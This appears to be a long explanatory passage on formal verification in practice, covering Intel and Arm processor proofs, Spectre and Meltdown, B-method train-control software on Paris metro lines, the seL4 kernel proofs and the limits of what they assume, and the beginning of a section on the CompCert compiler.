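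They argue for replacing tests outright because combining tests with proofs saves little. Coverage-driven testing relies on the chance that tests aimed at listed situations will also reach situations nobody thought of. So even after engineers have proved part of the design, they still have to exercise that part in tests to reach the unlisted situations around it. Adding proofs to full testing also looks like a poor investment, because testing has already found most of the bugs.

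For each microinstruction, the team proved that the result written back matches the specification. Each proof relied on assumptions about the surrounding circuit. The team proved the assumptions about circuitry within the same component using an invariant of roughly 800 parts, which had to be so large because the chip saves power by stopping the clock in idle areas. They turned the assumptions about other components into automatic checks that ran during simulations of the whole chip, and these checks exposed many assumptions that needed correcting. Because the design kept changing, the team reran some of the proofs every night and all of them every week.

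The work took about 20 person-years, with five to eight people at a time. The team was about the size of a normal testing team for such a component, perhaps slightly larger. Kaivola and colleagues also list the five bugs that the proofs missed.

| Bug | Where it surfaced | Why the proofs missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong signal when storing negative infinity in certain circumstances | Finished chip | The specification left this condition open |
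| Two threads send a setting at the same moment and one value is lost | Finished chip | Nobody had yet verified this logic |
| The wrong type of error report for some memory accesses | Finished chip | The circuit followed its protocol, but the protocol was wrong |
| A flag for inexact results raised by mistake | Whole-chip simulation | Specification and design had both inherited outdated material |
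| Reading a constant corrupts the flags of the next comparison | Whole-chip simulation | Nobody had yet verified this logic |

This component had three bugs in the finished chip, the fewest of any main component. The comparison is not quite fair, because some components are harder to get right than others, and this team had code and experience from several earlier projects. Still, no bug got past a finished proof of the right property. Intel kept the approach, and Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) described comprehensive verification of execution units as standard in virtually all Core processor projects of the previous two decades.

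### Arm's shared specification

Intel's engineers wrote their microinstruction specifications by hand, and errors in those specifications account for three of the five misses. Arm, which designs processors for other companies to build, reduced this risk by starting from a specification it already maintained. This official description of the instruction set defines what each instruction does to registers and memory, in a form that software can process. *End-to-End Verification of ARM Processors with ISA-Formal* (Reid, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes how Arm checks its designs against this specification.

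A processor works on several instructions at once, each at a different stage, so an ADD may need a value that the instruction before it has not yet stored. The method applies the official specification to the register contents just before an instruction takes effect and compares the result with the contents just after. A model checker searches for any sequence of surrounding instructions that causes a mismatch. This can expose faults in the arithmetic and in the control logic that passes values between instructions.

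Reid and colleagues applied the method to eight Arm processors at every stage of development and found bugs in all of them that would have been hard to find by simulation. They don't claim to have proved the processors correct. A model checker may only show that no short sequence of instructions causes a failure. Ploix (2026) describes how lowRISC, a non-profit chip developer, extended the method to CHERI-CVA6, a processor with built-in memory protection. Ploix calls the extension "fully convergent", meaning the tool completes its proofs instead of stopping at a bound.

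### Errors that no specification excluded

Intel's chips continued to have errata, which are known faults in a released product. In 1997, users discovered that a short instruction sequence beginning with the bytes F0 0F froze a Pentium until someone restarted it. Proofs about arithmetic could not have revealed this fault. Proofs about logic also don't cover electrical faults, like the one that had made some early 386 chips multiply wrongly at certain temperatures and voltages.

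Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attack that researchers disclosed in January 2018, exposed a larger omission. To avoid waiting, a modern processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, and the registers and memory look as if those instructions had never run. But any data they loaded into the cache, a small fast memory, stays there. In a typical Spectre attack, the discarded instructions read a secret byte and then load one of 256 memory locations, depending on the byte's value. The attacker then times a read from each location, and the fastest reveals the byte. Meltdown used the cache in a similar way to leak the operating system's memory. The processor let a program's early instructions read that memory before it enforced the ban on access.

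An instruction-set specification describes what registers and memory contain after each instruction. The discarded instructions change neither, so a vulnerable processor can fully satisfy the specification. The attacks could work even if every proof was correct, because nobody had stated that timing must not reveal secrets. According to *Formally Verifying Processor Security* (McLellan, 2019), the weakness had been present in modern processors for 20 years.

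Once engineers had a property to check, the existing tools proved useful. Bar Kama and Kaivola adapted Intel's symbolic simulation to look for data leaks in the execution cluster, which Intel had been verifying for years, and found previously unknown potential leaks.

### How many chip projects use formal tools

Intel and Arm are not typical of the chip industry. Siemens, which sells verification tools, and the Wilson Research Group regularly survey chip engineers. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* reports that in the 2022 survey, 35% of chip designs used formal property checking and 32% used automatic formal checks, which come with the properties built in. SemiWiki's *An Enduring Growth Challenge for Formal Verification* likewise puts use at 30 to 35% of designs and attributes about half of it to ready-made checks. Most chip projects therefore do not prove properties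 of their own. AI tools have spread faster. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) found that 82.8% of participants used them in verification beyond trials, though only 9.0% had integrated them broadly.

In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of the 320 participants on chip projects, or about 16 people, reported that their first version was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. From 2010 to 2020 the figure was mostly between 30 and 33%, but Siemens changed how it recruits participants in 2024, and Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) warns against direct comparison with earlier years. Logic errors remain a major reason for new versions, alongside problems with firmware, power, timing and security. The published summaries do not compare projects that use formal tools with projects that don't,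 so the decline is not evidence against the tools.

### Why hardware came before software

The Pentium affair showed how expensive a hardware error can be when nobody can patch it. The chip's microcode, the built-in instructions that control it, was stored in memory that could not be changed. Intel made microcode patchable in the Pentium Pro of 1995, originally for testing, but the patch area held only 60 microinstructions. Even an error that engineers catch in the first samples is costly, because the factory has to make new chips from the corrected design. A software company can often send out a fix within days, so it has less reason to pay for a proof in advance.

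Circuits are also easier to verify formally than programs. A multiplier has a fixed number of wires and finishes after a known number of clock cycles, while a program may use lists of any length and loops that run any number of times. Symbolic simulation can verify most execution units directly. It works less well on control logic, where the units depend on one another, so Intel's engineers had to find invariants for those parts themselves.

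Specifications last longer in hardware too. IEEE 754 dates from 1985, and every new Intel processor has to run programs written for the old ones. Engineers can therefore reuse a proof or adapt it to the next chip. Schubert reports that proving one property of the Pentium 4's memory unit first took about 12 person-quarters. Proving it for the next two versions of the chip took 5 and then 1.5, although a more powerful tool accounts for some of that saving.

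## Deriving train-control software from its specification with the B-method

With the B-method, which Jean-Raymond Abrial developed in the 1980s, engineers start from the specification and turn it into a program in small steps, proving each step as they go. Intel's engineers, by contrast, designed a circuit first and then proved that it met its specification. Because each step is proved, the finished program is known to refine the specification. Amazon's engineers had no such proof connecting their model to their code. Since the 1990s, engineers have used the B-method to write much of the software that keeps driverless metro trains apart.

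### From a rule about trains to a program

A development in B starts with an abstract machine, which consists of variables, an invariant and operations that change the variables. Railways divide their track into blocks and allow only one train in a block at a time. A small machine for this rule needs one variable, position, which gives the block each train is in. Its invariant is:

for any two different trains t and u, position(t) ≠ position(u)

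The machine's only operation, enter(t, b), handles a request by train t to move into block b:

if no train is in b, then position(t) := b; otherwise change nothing

From this text the tool generates an obligation to prove that, if no two trains share a block and no train is in b, then no two trains share a block after position(t) becomes b. The trains other than t have not moved, so no two of them share a block. Train t is now in b, and no other train is there because b was empty. If the engineer had forgotten the test for an empty block, the step about t would fail and the obligation would have no proof.

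The machine is not yet a program, because "no train is in b" is a statement about all trains and the specification language has no loops to check them one by one. A refinement adds an array called occupied, with one true-or-false entry per block. A second invariant links the array to the abstract variable: occupied[c] is TRUE exactly when some train is in block c. The operation becomes:

```
if occupied[b] = FALSE then
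    occupied[position[t]] := FALSE;
    occupied[b] := TRUE;
    position[t] := b
```

The new obligation is to show that the linking invariant still holds for every block c. If c is b, the entry is TRUE and train t is there. If c is the block that t has left, the entry is FALSE, which requires that no other train be in it, and the first invariant guarantees this. The other blocks are unchanged.

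Suppose a programmer updates the position first and clears the old block last. When the last line runs, position[t] is already b, so the line marks b as free while a train is in it, and the program may send a second train in. The case where c is b then requires FALSE to equal TRUE, so the engineer can't finish the proof.

Refinement continues until the text uses only integers, Booleans, arrays and ordinary program steps. A translator then converts it into a language such as Ada or C. The slides *Using B as a High Level Programming Language in an Industrial Project*, by Badeau and Amelot (2005), show the same refinement in real software for an airport shuttle, where a set of occupied blocks becomes a Boolean array. Real controllers have to infer where the trains are, so one of the shuttle's safety properties is that the set includes any block for which a detector reports a train. The small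 machine above also assumes that a train is always in exactly one block, and all its proof obligations can be proved even though a real train straddles two blocks as it crosses a boundary.

### Line 14 and the Roissy shuttle

The Paris transport operator RATP began using formal methods with SACEM, a speed-control system for one of its suburban lines. *B*, a presentation for RATP (Pelhate, 2001), recounts that nobody could be certain the tests were sufficient. Engineers respecified the software formally, and the proofs exposed about 20 design and coding errors. The system entered service in 1988, a year late. RATP, the French railways and a public research institute later put 3 million euros into a five-year programme to strengthen the prototype B tools, according to slides from Atelier B (2021), the toolset the programme produced.

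The first big test was Météor, the driverless line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in October 1998. Matra Transport International, now part of Siemens, supplied it. Abrial, in *Formal Methods*, compares it with the driverless shuttle at Roissy airport, which opened in April 2007. In both projects engineers used B only for the safety-critical part, about a third of the software. On each computer that part runs as a single uninterruptible task that repeats every 350 milliseconds, so the interleavings that lost the counter's update cannot occur inside it.

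| | Line 14 | Roissy shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of B | 115,000 | 183,000 |
| Lines of Ada generated | 86,000 | 158,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Proved automatically | 91.9% | 96.7% |
| Work on the remaining proofs | 7.1 person-months | 4.6 person-months |

Abrial estimated the person-months by assuming 15 proofs a day. *New Ways of Using Formal Models in Industry* (Leuschel, 2021) gives a lower figure, 83%, for the share of line 14's proofs that were completed automatically. Neither project used unit tests, which check each small piece of a program separately. The engineers relied on the proofs instead and tested the software as a whole.

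Roissy needed less proof work for more code largely because Siemens had built tools that carry out routine refinements. These tools produced 64% of the B text but made the generated code about 10% less efficient. People still had to write the abstract model. Badeau and Amelot attribute 55% of the labour to that stage, and a third of that labour went on analysing documents and asking questions about them. The requirements came from an older shuttle at Chicago's O'Hare airport, and Abrial reports that adapting them caused problems that engineers found only while building the model. The software also kept growing, and ClearSy's *Development of SIL4 safety software for the fixed automatisms* lists 186,440 lines of safety-critical Ada for the finished section controllers and another 50,085 for an alarm unit.

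*Interfacing Automatic Proof Agents in Atelier B*, by Burdy, Déharbe and Prun (2017), mentions a later controller with about 500,000 lines of B and 160,000 proof obligations. Siemens has adapted the line 14 product for many other metros, recently including line 4 in Paris, according to Leuschel's *Programming in B* (2024). Alstom's Urbalis 400 runs on more than 100 metro lines and had about a quarter of the world market for radio-based train control in 2020, according to *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020), by Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues at ClearSy, the French company that develops Atelier B.

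ClearSy also builds controllers for the doors along platform edges. For a trial on line 13 in Paris, it wrote 3,500 lines of B with about 1,000 proof obligations, and people took two days to prove the 10% that the prover could not handle. *Formal Methods in Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (Lecomte, 2007) reports no faults in eight months and about 96,000 train stops. This project did need unit tests, because the certified hardware required engineers to enter the program by hand in a graphical editor instead of using a qualified translator.

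### What lies outside the proof

In a B development, the trusted computing base includes the requirements, the track data, the tools and the computer on the train, and railways have a separate defence for each.

People write the requirements in ordinary language, and two or three lines of jargon can take a page of logic to express. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, 2009) mentions a metro autopilot that could not stop a train at a platform because of an error in its specification. Engineers inspect the abstract model against the requirements and also animate it, running it step by step on chosen scenarios. In one of Lecomte's examples, animation showed that a proved model of a USB device violated the USB protocol because one condition was too strict.

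Event-B, a variant that Abrial introduced in the 1990s, lets engineers prove properties of the whole railway before they specify its software. A model consists of events, such as a train moving, a sensor failing or a staff member following a procedure. Each event has a condition for when it can happen and a description of what it changes. From 2010 to 2012 ClearSy used Event-B on a new control system for line 7 of the New York subway and proved that it prevents collisions, derailments and excessive speed. The team extracted the designers' own argument for why the system is safe and checked it in a collection of models one or two pages long, without trying to model everything. A second New York project reused the models and took half the effort.

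Track data need their own checks because the proved program is generic. It reads each line's layout from tables, and the proofs assume those tables have certain properties. On line 14, RATP converted the finished tables back into the original data, compared the two, and found a great many errors. On later lines, engineers could spend more than six months checking 100,000 items by hand against 1,000 rules. Atelier B's prover could not handle tables of that size, so Siemens and others used ProB, a model checker from the University of Düsseldorf. Lecomte and colleagues say ProB cut the check to minutes, not counting the time to write the rules in B.

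A proof of a program does not catch a wrong value in its data, which can be as dangerous as a mistake in the code. On 22 December 2019 a French high-speed train took a set of points at 165 km/h where the limit was 100. CERTIFER's *Evaluation du processus de paramétrage* (2021) reports that the official investigation attributed this to a wrong parameter in the trackside computer that authorises train movements.

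Writing the rules is now the slow part, and ClearSy has begun to use AI for it. Lecomte and Germain (2026), in *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language*, had the language model Claude draft 82 rules for the European train control system. One of them requires transponders in the same group to be at least 5 metres apart. Engineers review the drafts, and a solver applies them to the data. In a trial of the first 42 rules, a layout with planted errors violated seven, each because of one of those errors. Coverage of the official specifications is still narrow. The team extracted 147 rules from them, but only 43 can be checked from its track model, and it has formalised 22 of those. The other 60 of the 82 drafts are engineering and consistency rules.

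Atelier B's proof tool is a weaker point than those of Isabelle or Lean because it has no small kernel that checks every proof. Its prover applies a large collection of rules, engineers may add their own, and a single false rule could make it accept a false proof obligation. Before line 14 opened, RATP had outside experts examine the prover, commissioned a second prover to check most of the rules, and set up a committee to prove the rest by hand. Of the 290 rules to validate in the Roissy project, the second prover validated 243 automatically, and people validated 20 entirely by hand.

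Engineers guard against translation errors by translating the B model twice. ClearSy's platform for small controllers uses two different compilers to turn the same model into machine code. Two processors each run both versions and compare all four results, and a processor whose results don't match restarts. The comparison also catches hardware faults, but it cannot catch a mistake in the B model, because all four copies share it.

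Roissy instead used a single coded processor, which stores numbers in a form that exposes corruption. In a simple code, the program multiplies every number by 97. It stores 3 as 291 and 4 as 388, and their sum, 679, is 97 times 7. If a fault flips one bit of the result, it is no longer a multiple of 97, so a divisibility check detects the error. Practical codes also add a signature to each variable to detect when the processor has used the wrong variable.

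### Weighing the claim that nobody found a bug

Lecomte wrote in 2007 that nobody had found a bug in line 14's safety-critical software after the proofs, either in later tests or in nine years of service, and that it was still at version 1.0. He repeated the claim in 2009. In slides from 2021, Leuschel also gave the version as 1.0 and wrote that the software had not caused a single issue. In January 2022, ClearSy's *Two decades of industrial exploitation of the B formal method* advertised more than 20 years of bug-free generated software. These claims come from the company behind the tool and a researcher who works closely with it, and none of the accounts includes a log of faults.

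RATP's own validation, however, found anomalies in the safety-critical software. *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000) describes a team that worked in parallel with the supplier, built 23 models of its own and ran more than 5,000 tests. It raised 400 safety criticisms of the specifications and found 110 anomalies across three versions of three applications. The supplier corrected all the safety-critical ones before the final release. Boulanger and Gallardo do not say how many anomalies were in code that the supplier had already proved. Some may have come from unfinished versions, and others from specifications that the code followed faithfully.

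Both accounts can be true if "bug" means a place where the proved code departs from its specification. That definition excludes wrong requirements, wrong track data, hardware faults and anything in the two-thirds of the software written without B. The autopilot that could not stop at a platform would count as bug-free. For similar reasons, Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) decline to call any program "bug-free" in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, a survey of more than 30 systems. The narrower claim that the proved code matches its specification is credible, and impressive for 86,000 lines of code. The 5,000 tests and the 400 criticisms also contributed a good deal to the safety of line 14.

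### Why B stayed on the railways

In the experience of Lecomte and colleagues, companies adopt a formal method only if a standard or a customer requires it, or if it makes some task about ten times faster. On the railways, the requirement first came from a customer, RATP, which paid for the tools, worked out how to assess the proofs and insisted on B for line 14. Certifiers then became used to B. Siemens and Alstom together had about 80% of the world metro market in the 2000s, so persuading those two suppliers was nearly enough. Both could also reuse their models from one line to the next.

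The software also suited the method. A train controller repeats a fixed cycle and works mostly with Booleans and integers. Badeau and Amelot call their process suitable for logical software without floating-point numbers, a restriction that excludes a lot of engineering code. Pelhate adds that B does not cover real-time behaviour or the basic software on which the application runs.

Attempts in other industries lacked one or more of these advantages. Smart-card makers used Event-B because certification at a certain security level required formal models, but a later version of the standard moved that requirement up a level. ClearSy and the chip maker STMicroelectronics derived a circuit design from a proved specification. The circuit passed its tests and had about as many gates as the manual design, but the work needed dozens of refinements and ClearSy's best engineers, and the technique was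 not widely adopted. A French car manufacturer had 52 vehicle functions modelled in 30,000 lines of B to help mechanics diagnose faults, but nobody proved anything about the model.

Deriving software with B also requires reorganising a project around proofs and hiring people who are comfortable with abstraction. Data validation requires neither, because a company can run the checks at the end of its existing process. It has spread to General Electric, Thales and the French main-line railways, though it too is still used mostly in railways.

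## Proving an operating-system kernel correct: seL4

An operating-system kernel is harder to prove correct than a train controller. It shares memory and processor time among programs its developers have never seen, follows pointers (addresses in memory) at almost every step, and must respond to interrupts from devices. On 29 July 2009, a research group in Australia finished a machine-checked proof that the C code of the seL4 kernel meets its specification. The group and its successors have extended the proof since, and their release notes show the kinds of fault still found in a proved kernel.

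### Why the kernel is so small

A kernel runs in the processor's privileged mode. The hardware can stop an ordinary program from writing outside its own memory, but nothing restrains the kernel, so a single kernel bug can damage any part of the system. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. A microkernel keeps in privileged mode only what cannot work outside it, and leaves file systems, networking and device drivers to ordinary programs. In 2009 the seL4 microkernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code.

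A small kernel can still be unsafe. Gernot Heiser of UNSW Sydney, in a 2026 article also titled *seL4*, points to critical vulnerabilities in three commercial systems built on microkernels. But small size makes a proof feasible. According to Heiser, the proof effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times the effort. Dividing the code into modules can reduce this, but the functions of a minimal microkernel depend on one another too much to separate easily.

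The group designed seL4 from scratch with the proof in mind. *seL4*, the 2009 paper in which Klein and colleagues reported the result, explains the main design decisions. The kernel normally switches interrupts off while it runs, so nothing can change its data halfway through an operation. Some operations, such as deleting a large object, would then delay interrupts for too long, so the programmers chose a few points at which the kernel checks for a waiting interrupt. If it finds one, it leaves the operation, handles the interrupt and later restarts the operation, establishing all its preconditions again. The proof covers only a single processor core, where this design rules out the kind of interleaving that lost the counter's update.

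Memory management is unusual too. At start-up the kernel hands all free memory to the first program, which divides it among the others. A program that wants a new thread has to supply the memory for the kernel's record of that thread, so it cannot use up memory that the kernel needs for another program. The proof therefore has to show only that the mechanism is safe, not that programs divide memory sensibly.

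Programs get access to memory and to one another through capabilities, which are tokens that identify an object and carry rights to use it. A program with no capability for a communication channel cannot send anything over it. Whoever granted a capability can also revoke it.

The operating-system developers and the proof specialists worked from a shared prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation. The prototype could run real programs on simulated hardware, and the proof specialists could import it into their proof assistant. The developers then rewrote it by hand in C to make it fast. They avoided some C features that would have complicated the proof, including `goto`, calls through function pointers and taking the address of a local variable.

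### From the specification to the machine code

The proof in Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant Isabelle with higher-order logic, connects three descriptions of the kernel. They differ in how much they fix, as the scheduler shows:

1. The abstract specification lets the scheduler pick any thread that is ready to run, or an idle thread.
2. The executable specification, which comes from the Haskell prototype, makes the scheduler search a set of queues for the ready thread with the highest priority. Threads of equal priority take turns.
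3. The C code does the same with pointers and arrays.

To prove that one description refines another, the group defined a relation R between the states of the two descriptions. Suppose R holds between an abstract state a and a concrete state c. For every step the concrete kernel can take from c to some c′, there must be an abstract step from a to some a′ such that R holds between a′ and c′. If this is true of every kind of step, no sequence of steps can take the concrete kernel outside what the abstract one allows.

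For the scheduler, the concrete step takes a thread from a queue, and the matching abstract step picks the same thread. These steps match only if every thread the scheduler can take from a queue is ready to run. The queues duplicate information stored in each thread's record, so the proof needs an invariant that the two agree. Every kernel operation must preserve this invariant, even operations unrelated to scheduling, because a stray write through a pointer could damage a queue.

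The group proved about 80 such invariants, which took 80% of the effort of the step from the abstract to the executable specification. Some also make the kernel faster. Before the kernel reuses a block of memory, it must check that nothing still refers to it. The invariants guarantee that any remaining reference would appear at a known place in one data structure, so a quick comparison of pointers can replace a search of the whole system.

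The model deliberately allows a program running on the kernel to change any memory it can access, in any way, whenever it is running, so the model covers buggy and malicious programs as well as well-behaved ones.

The top-level theorem, proved in 2009, is that whatever programs do or request, the C code responds only in ways the abstract specification allows. If the proof's assumptions hold, the code cannot crash, because the specification describes no crashes, and it cannot follow a null pointer, write past the end of an array or fail to return from a call. Klein and colleagues were careful not to call the kernel secure, since "secure" needs its own definition and depends on the application.

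Later work extended the chain of proofs at both ends. At the bottom, a separate set of tools proves that the compiled machine code means the same as the C code in the Isabelle proof. At the top, researchers proved theorems about security. Under the integrity theorem, a program can change only what its capabilities authorise it to change.

Confidentiality limits what a program can learn. If two runs start in states that differ only in program A's data, and the policy gives A no route to program B, then B must observe the same things in both runs. The policy may let information travel from A to B through an encryption program while forbidding a direct route. Refinement alone does not preserve confidentiality. A specification that lets the scheduler pick any ready thread also allows a scheduler that picks according to a secret, and B could then learn the secret from when it gets to run.

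*seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* proves that a modified version of the kernel, 8,830 lines of C, enforces confidentiality. Slides from NICTA (2013), the Australian research institute where the group then worked, list the restrictions. Devices may not write to memory directly or deliver interrupts, and the theorem does not cover timing. Users also had to set a fixed amount of time for each group of programs when they compiled the kernel. Proofcraft (2026), a company that leaders of the verification work founded in 2021, relaxed this rule in release 15.0.0. A system can now load different schedules for different phases, such as one with longer turns while virtual machines start up.

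### Bugs found on the way

Proving that the executable specification matched the abstract one led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. Roughly half corrected errors in algorithms or design, such as a missing check on a program's input or an operation that broke an invariant partway through. The group made the other half to simplify the proof.

The step from the executable specification to C exposed 160 bugs, only 16 of which had been found by testing, early use and static analysis. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification or places that a programmer had forgotten to update, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. None was a deeper algorithmic error, because the programmers had worked from a specification that already defined the algorithms. The comparison with testing slightly favors the proof, because the code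 was new and years of use would have exposed more of the 160.

### Which assumptions remain

The 2009 proof took several things for granted. Seventeen years later most of them still stand.

| Assumption in 2009 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The C compiler is correct | No longer needed where there is a proof of the machine code, as for the 32-bit Arm board Sabre Lite |
| The assembly code is correct | Still an assumption, now for about 340 lines on Arm and a similar number on other processors |
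| The hardware behaves as the model predicts | Still an assumption |
| The kernel manages caches and stored address translations correctly | Still an assumption |
| The start-up code, about 1,200 lines of C in 2009, is correct | Still an assumption, though the group once verified the design of an earlier version |

The seL4 Foundation, which looks after the project, says that people thoroughly review the unproved low-level parts. Its *What the Proofs Assume* adds that the hardware must run within its operating conditions and that nobody may tamper with it. Heiser's example of what can go wrong is Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads the same memory cells so often that the contents of neighbouring cells change.

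No configuration in the Foundation's list, *Verified Configurations*, covers start-up, the debugging interfaces or the hardware unit that restricts which memory a device can reach.

### The proofs in 2026

Proofcraft finished the confidentiality proof for seL4 on 64-bit Arm in August 2026, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The functional correctness proof was finished in 2024 and the integrity proof in 2025. So a new processor family needs its own round of proofs, even though most of the kernel's design stays the same.

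Another long-standing gap concerned systems that mix critical and less critical tasks. Heiser gives the example of a control loop that needs 20 milliseconds of processor time in every 100. If the loop has absolute priority, the machine may lose network packets while it runs. But a faulty network driver could keep the loop from getting the time it needs if the driver has priority. seL4's mixed-criticality configuration, MCS, lets the driver interrupt the loop but limits it to, say, 2 microseconds in every 10. Proofcraft completed the first functional correctness proof for MCS on RISC-V processors in June 2026 and is now adapting it to 64-bit Arm.

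The proof does not show that the control loop always meets its deadline. To show that, engineers need an upper limit on how long each kernel operation can take. Researchers calculated these limits for an older Arm processor, but the analysis became outdated when Arm stopped publishing instruction timings. They recently redid it for open-source 64-bit RISC-V processors.

Most modern processors have several cores, and seL4 has no verified configuration that uses more than one. Proofcraft is extending the proofs to a design that runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core, so that several cores don't change the same kernel data.

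### The faults in release 16.0.0

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes three security faults and a longer list of other faults. It says the MCS proofs uncovered some of them but doesn't specify which. Three fixes are labelled MCS, so the faults they correct are the most likely candidates.

| Fault | Severity | Did it affect a verified configuration? |
|---|---|---|
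| A cache operation can crash the kernel on 32-bit Arm | Critical | Yes, through the assumption about cache operations |
| A virtual machine and its monitor program can together run their own code inside the kernel on 64-bit x86 | Critical | No |
| On Arm with virtual machines, one guest system can overwrite a register value belonging to another | Medium | Yes, through the assumption about switching between threads |
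| Two places in MCS leave out information about an error | No rating | No, since MCS had no finished proof before June 2026 |
| MCS omits a check on a queue when it handles virtual machines on Arm | No rating | No, since the MCS proof for Arm is unfinished |

The crash on 32-bit Arm had been possible in every earlier version. A program maps a page of memory and then removes the page table that the mapping depends on. The program still holds a capability for the page, but that capability is now out of date. If the program asks the kernel to perform a cache operation on the page, the kernel uses an address that is no longer mapped. The processor raises a fault while the kernel is running, and the whole system crashes.

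The kernel should have checked that the page was still mapped. The proof did not require this check because it assumes that cache operations are harmless to the C program. Klein and colleagues had warned in 2009 that this is "only true if they are used correctly". The theorem is therefore still valid, but a verified configuration could have had a critical crash. Only a program with fairly wide authority could cause the crash, and systems built with the two standard construction kits, Microkit and CAmkES, do not give their components the necessary capabilities.

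Earlier security faults were in configurations that had not been verified. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) fixed a null-pointer crash in an unverified configuration for multicore Arm processors with virtual machines. The proof rules out this kind of error in the configurations it covers. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) fixed a crash that could occur only in unverified x86 configurations.

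After the August proof, developers audited the code that no proof covers, including such code inside verified configurations. In *seL4 News*, the seL4 Foundation announced the resulting release, 17.0.0, and thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) describes a similar search of the Linux kernel, which has no such proofs. A single run of an AI system found and confirmed 948 flaws that let someone with limited access to a Linux machine gain greater privileges. The numbers are hard to compare because the Linux kernel does far more than seL4. On seL4, ordinary programs would do much of that work, and they would have bugs too, but they would not have the kernel's privileges.

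### Attackers on board a helicopter

The best-known trial of seL4 came from HACMS, the hack-resistant vehicle programme that Fisher and colleagues describe. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had engineers rebuild the software of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter in separate compartments on seL4. In 2015 DARPA gave professional attackers control of one compartment and six weeks to reach the others, but they could not break out or disrupt the helicopter's operation. DARPA offered another seL4-based drone to hackers at the DEF CON conference in 2021, and according to Heiser, nobody compromised it.

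These trials tested more than the kernel's proof, because HACMS engineers had also rewritten other software with formal methods. A well-built but unverified microkernel might also have withstood attack for six weeks. The trials are good evidence for dividing a vehicle's software into compartments, but the proof is better evidence about attacks that nobody on the team thought of.

According to Heiser, the Chinese car maker NIO has used seL4 in production cars since the ONVO L60 of 2024, the company MEP has built it into a system for voice communication between aircraft and the ground, and seL4 also runs in national security systems. Adoption has been slow because seL4 comes without a file system, networking or device drivers. Most teams that have succeeded with seL4 so far either worked closely with its creators or hired several graduates from their university.

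Andronick points out in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that someone who downloads seL4 may not have a verified kernel. Proofcraft calls MCS indispensable for mixed-criticality real-time uses such as cars, but MCS had no finished proof on any processor when the L60 went on sale. Even a verified kernel isolates programs only if engineers design and initialise the system properly.

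### What isolation is worth

Anjana Rajan, a former White House cyber official, raised a broader objection in a keynote abstract for the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026). She argued that a system can remain unpredictable even when every component behaves exactly as proved. This is consistent with seL4's theorems, which cover the kernel but don't rule out errors in the software running on it, such as a flight controller that calculates the wrong angle.

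Isolation limits how far a fault can spread. Suppose an attacker takes over a drone's camera software, which has a capability to send pictures to the navigation program but none for the flight controller. The attacker cannot read or change the flight controller's memory. Engineers can concentrate their checks on the flight controller and the few programs that can communicate with it, without having to trust the camera software.

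But the attacker can still send false pictures. If the navigation program relies on them and passes on a bad course, the drone may crash even though the kernel has enforced every rule. The attacker can also switch the camera off, and no kernel can make a broken component work. And if an engineer mistakenly gives the camera a capability for the flight controller, the kernel will allow the access.

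Isolation is also incomplete at the hardware level. Rewriting every device driver is impractical, so LionsOS, an operating system that Heiser's university is building on seL4, can run unmodified Linux drivers in virtual machines. It uses a hardware unit to keep each device within its own memory, but no verified configuration covers that unit, so this part of the protection depends on unproved code. Heiser warns against using such drivers for safety-critical devices because they rely on a large amount of other code.

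The proofs also do not yet cover timing leaks, in which a program learns secrets from how long its own memory accesses take, as with Spectre. Sison (2026) cites tests in which the x86 and Arm processors lacked instructions to clear much of the state that programs leave in a core, so some of these leaks could not be closed. Sison and colleagues are adding protection against timing leaks to the Isabelle proofs, but the kernel will need processors that provide the missing instructions.

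The most promising approach for the programs that run on top of the kernel is to keep them small as well. In LionsOS, most components of a sample payment terminal have fewer than 500 lines of code. A LionsOS network driver has 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same device has 4,775. Early experiments suggest that automated tools can verify components of this size one at a time, relying on seL4 to enforce the boundaries between them.

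## Compiling with CompCert, and testing software that has been proved correct

A proof about C code covers the source code, but the processor runs the machine code that the compiler produces from it. If the compiler changes the program's meaning, the program can crash or give a wrong answer even though the proof is valid. The seL4 developers dealt with this by checking their kernel's machine code after compiling it. The alternative is to prove the compiler correct, so that one proof covers every program it compiles. Researchers at the French institute INRIA did this for CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language.

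Compilers do make such errors. The version of the widely used GCC compiler in Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 mistranslated a function that sets x to 1 and y to 255 and returns whether x is greater than y, so that the compiled function returned true. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports that this happened at every level of optimisation, but only in Ubuntu's modified GCC. Such errors can also cost money directly, as a fault in the Vyper compiler for smart contracts did.

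Makers of safety-critical software have often switched off optimisation and reviewed the machine code by hand. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy, CompCert's main developer, calls these precautions costly and incomplete.

### What CompCert guarantees

CompCert's *Context and motivations* gives the theorem, which applies to any source program S and compiled program C:

if the compiler turns S into C without reporting an error, every observable behaviour of C is a possible observable behaviour of S

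In other words, C refines S. A program's observable behaviour consists of its inputs and outputs, in order, and whether it finishes normally, stops with an error or runs forever. It does not include running time or memory use.

A source program can have several possible behaviours because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler. In the expression f() + g(), either function may run first. If f prints "a" and g prints "b", the source allows both "ab" and "ba", and the compiled program needs to produce only one of them.

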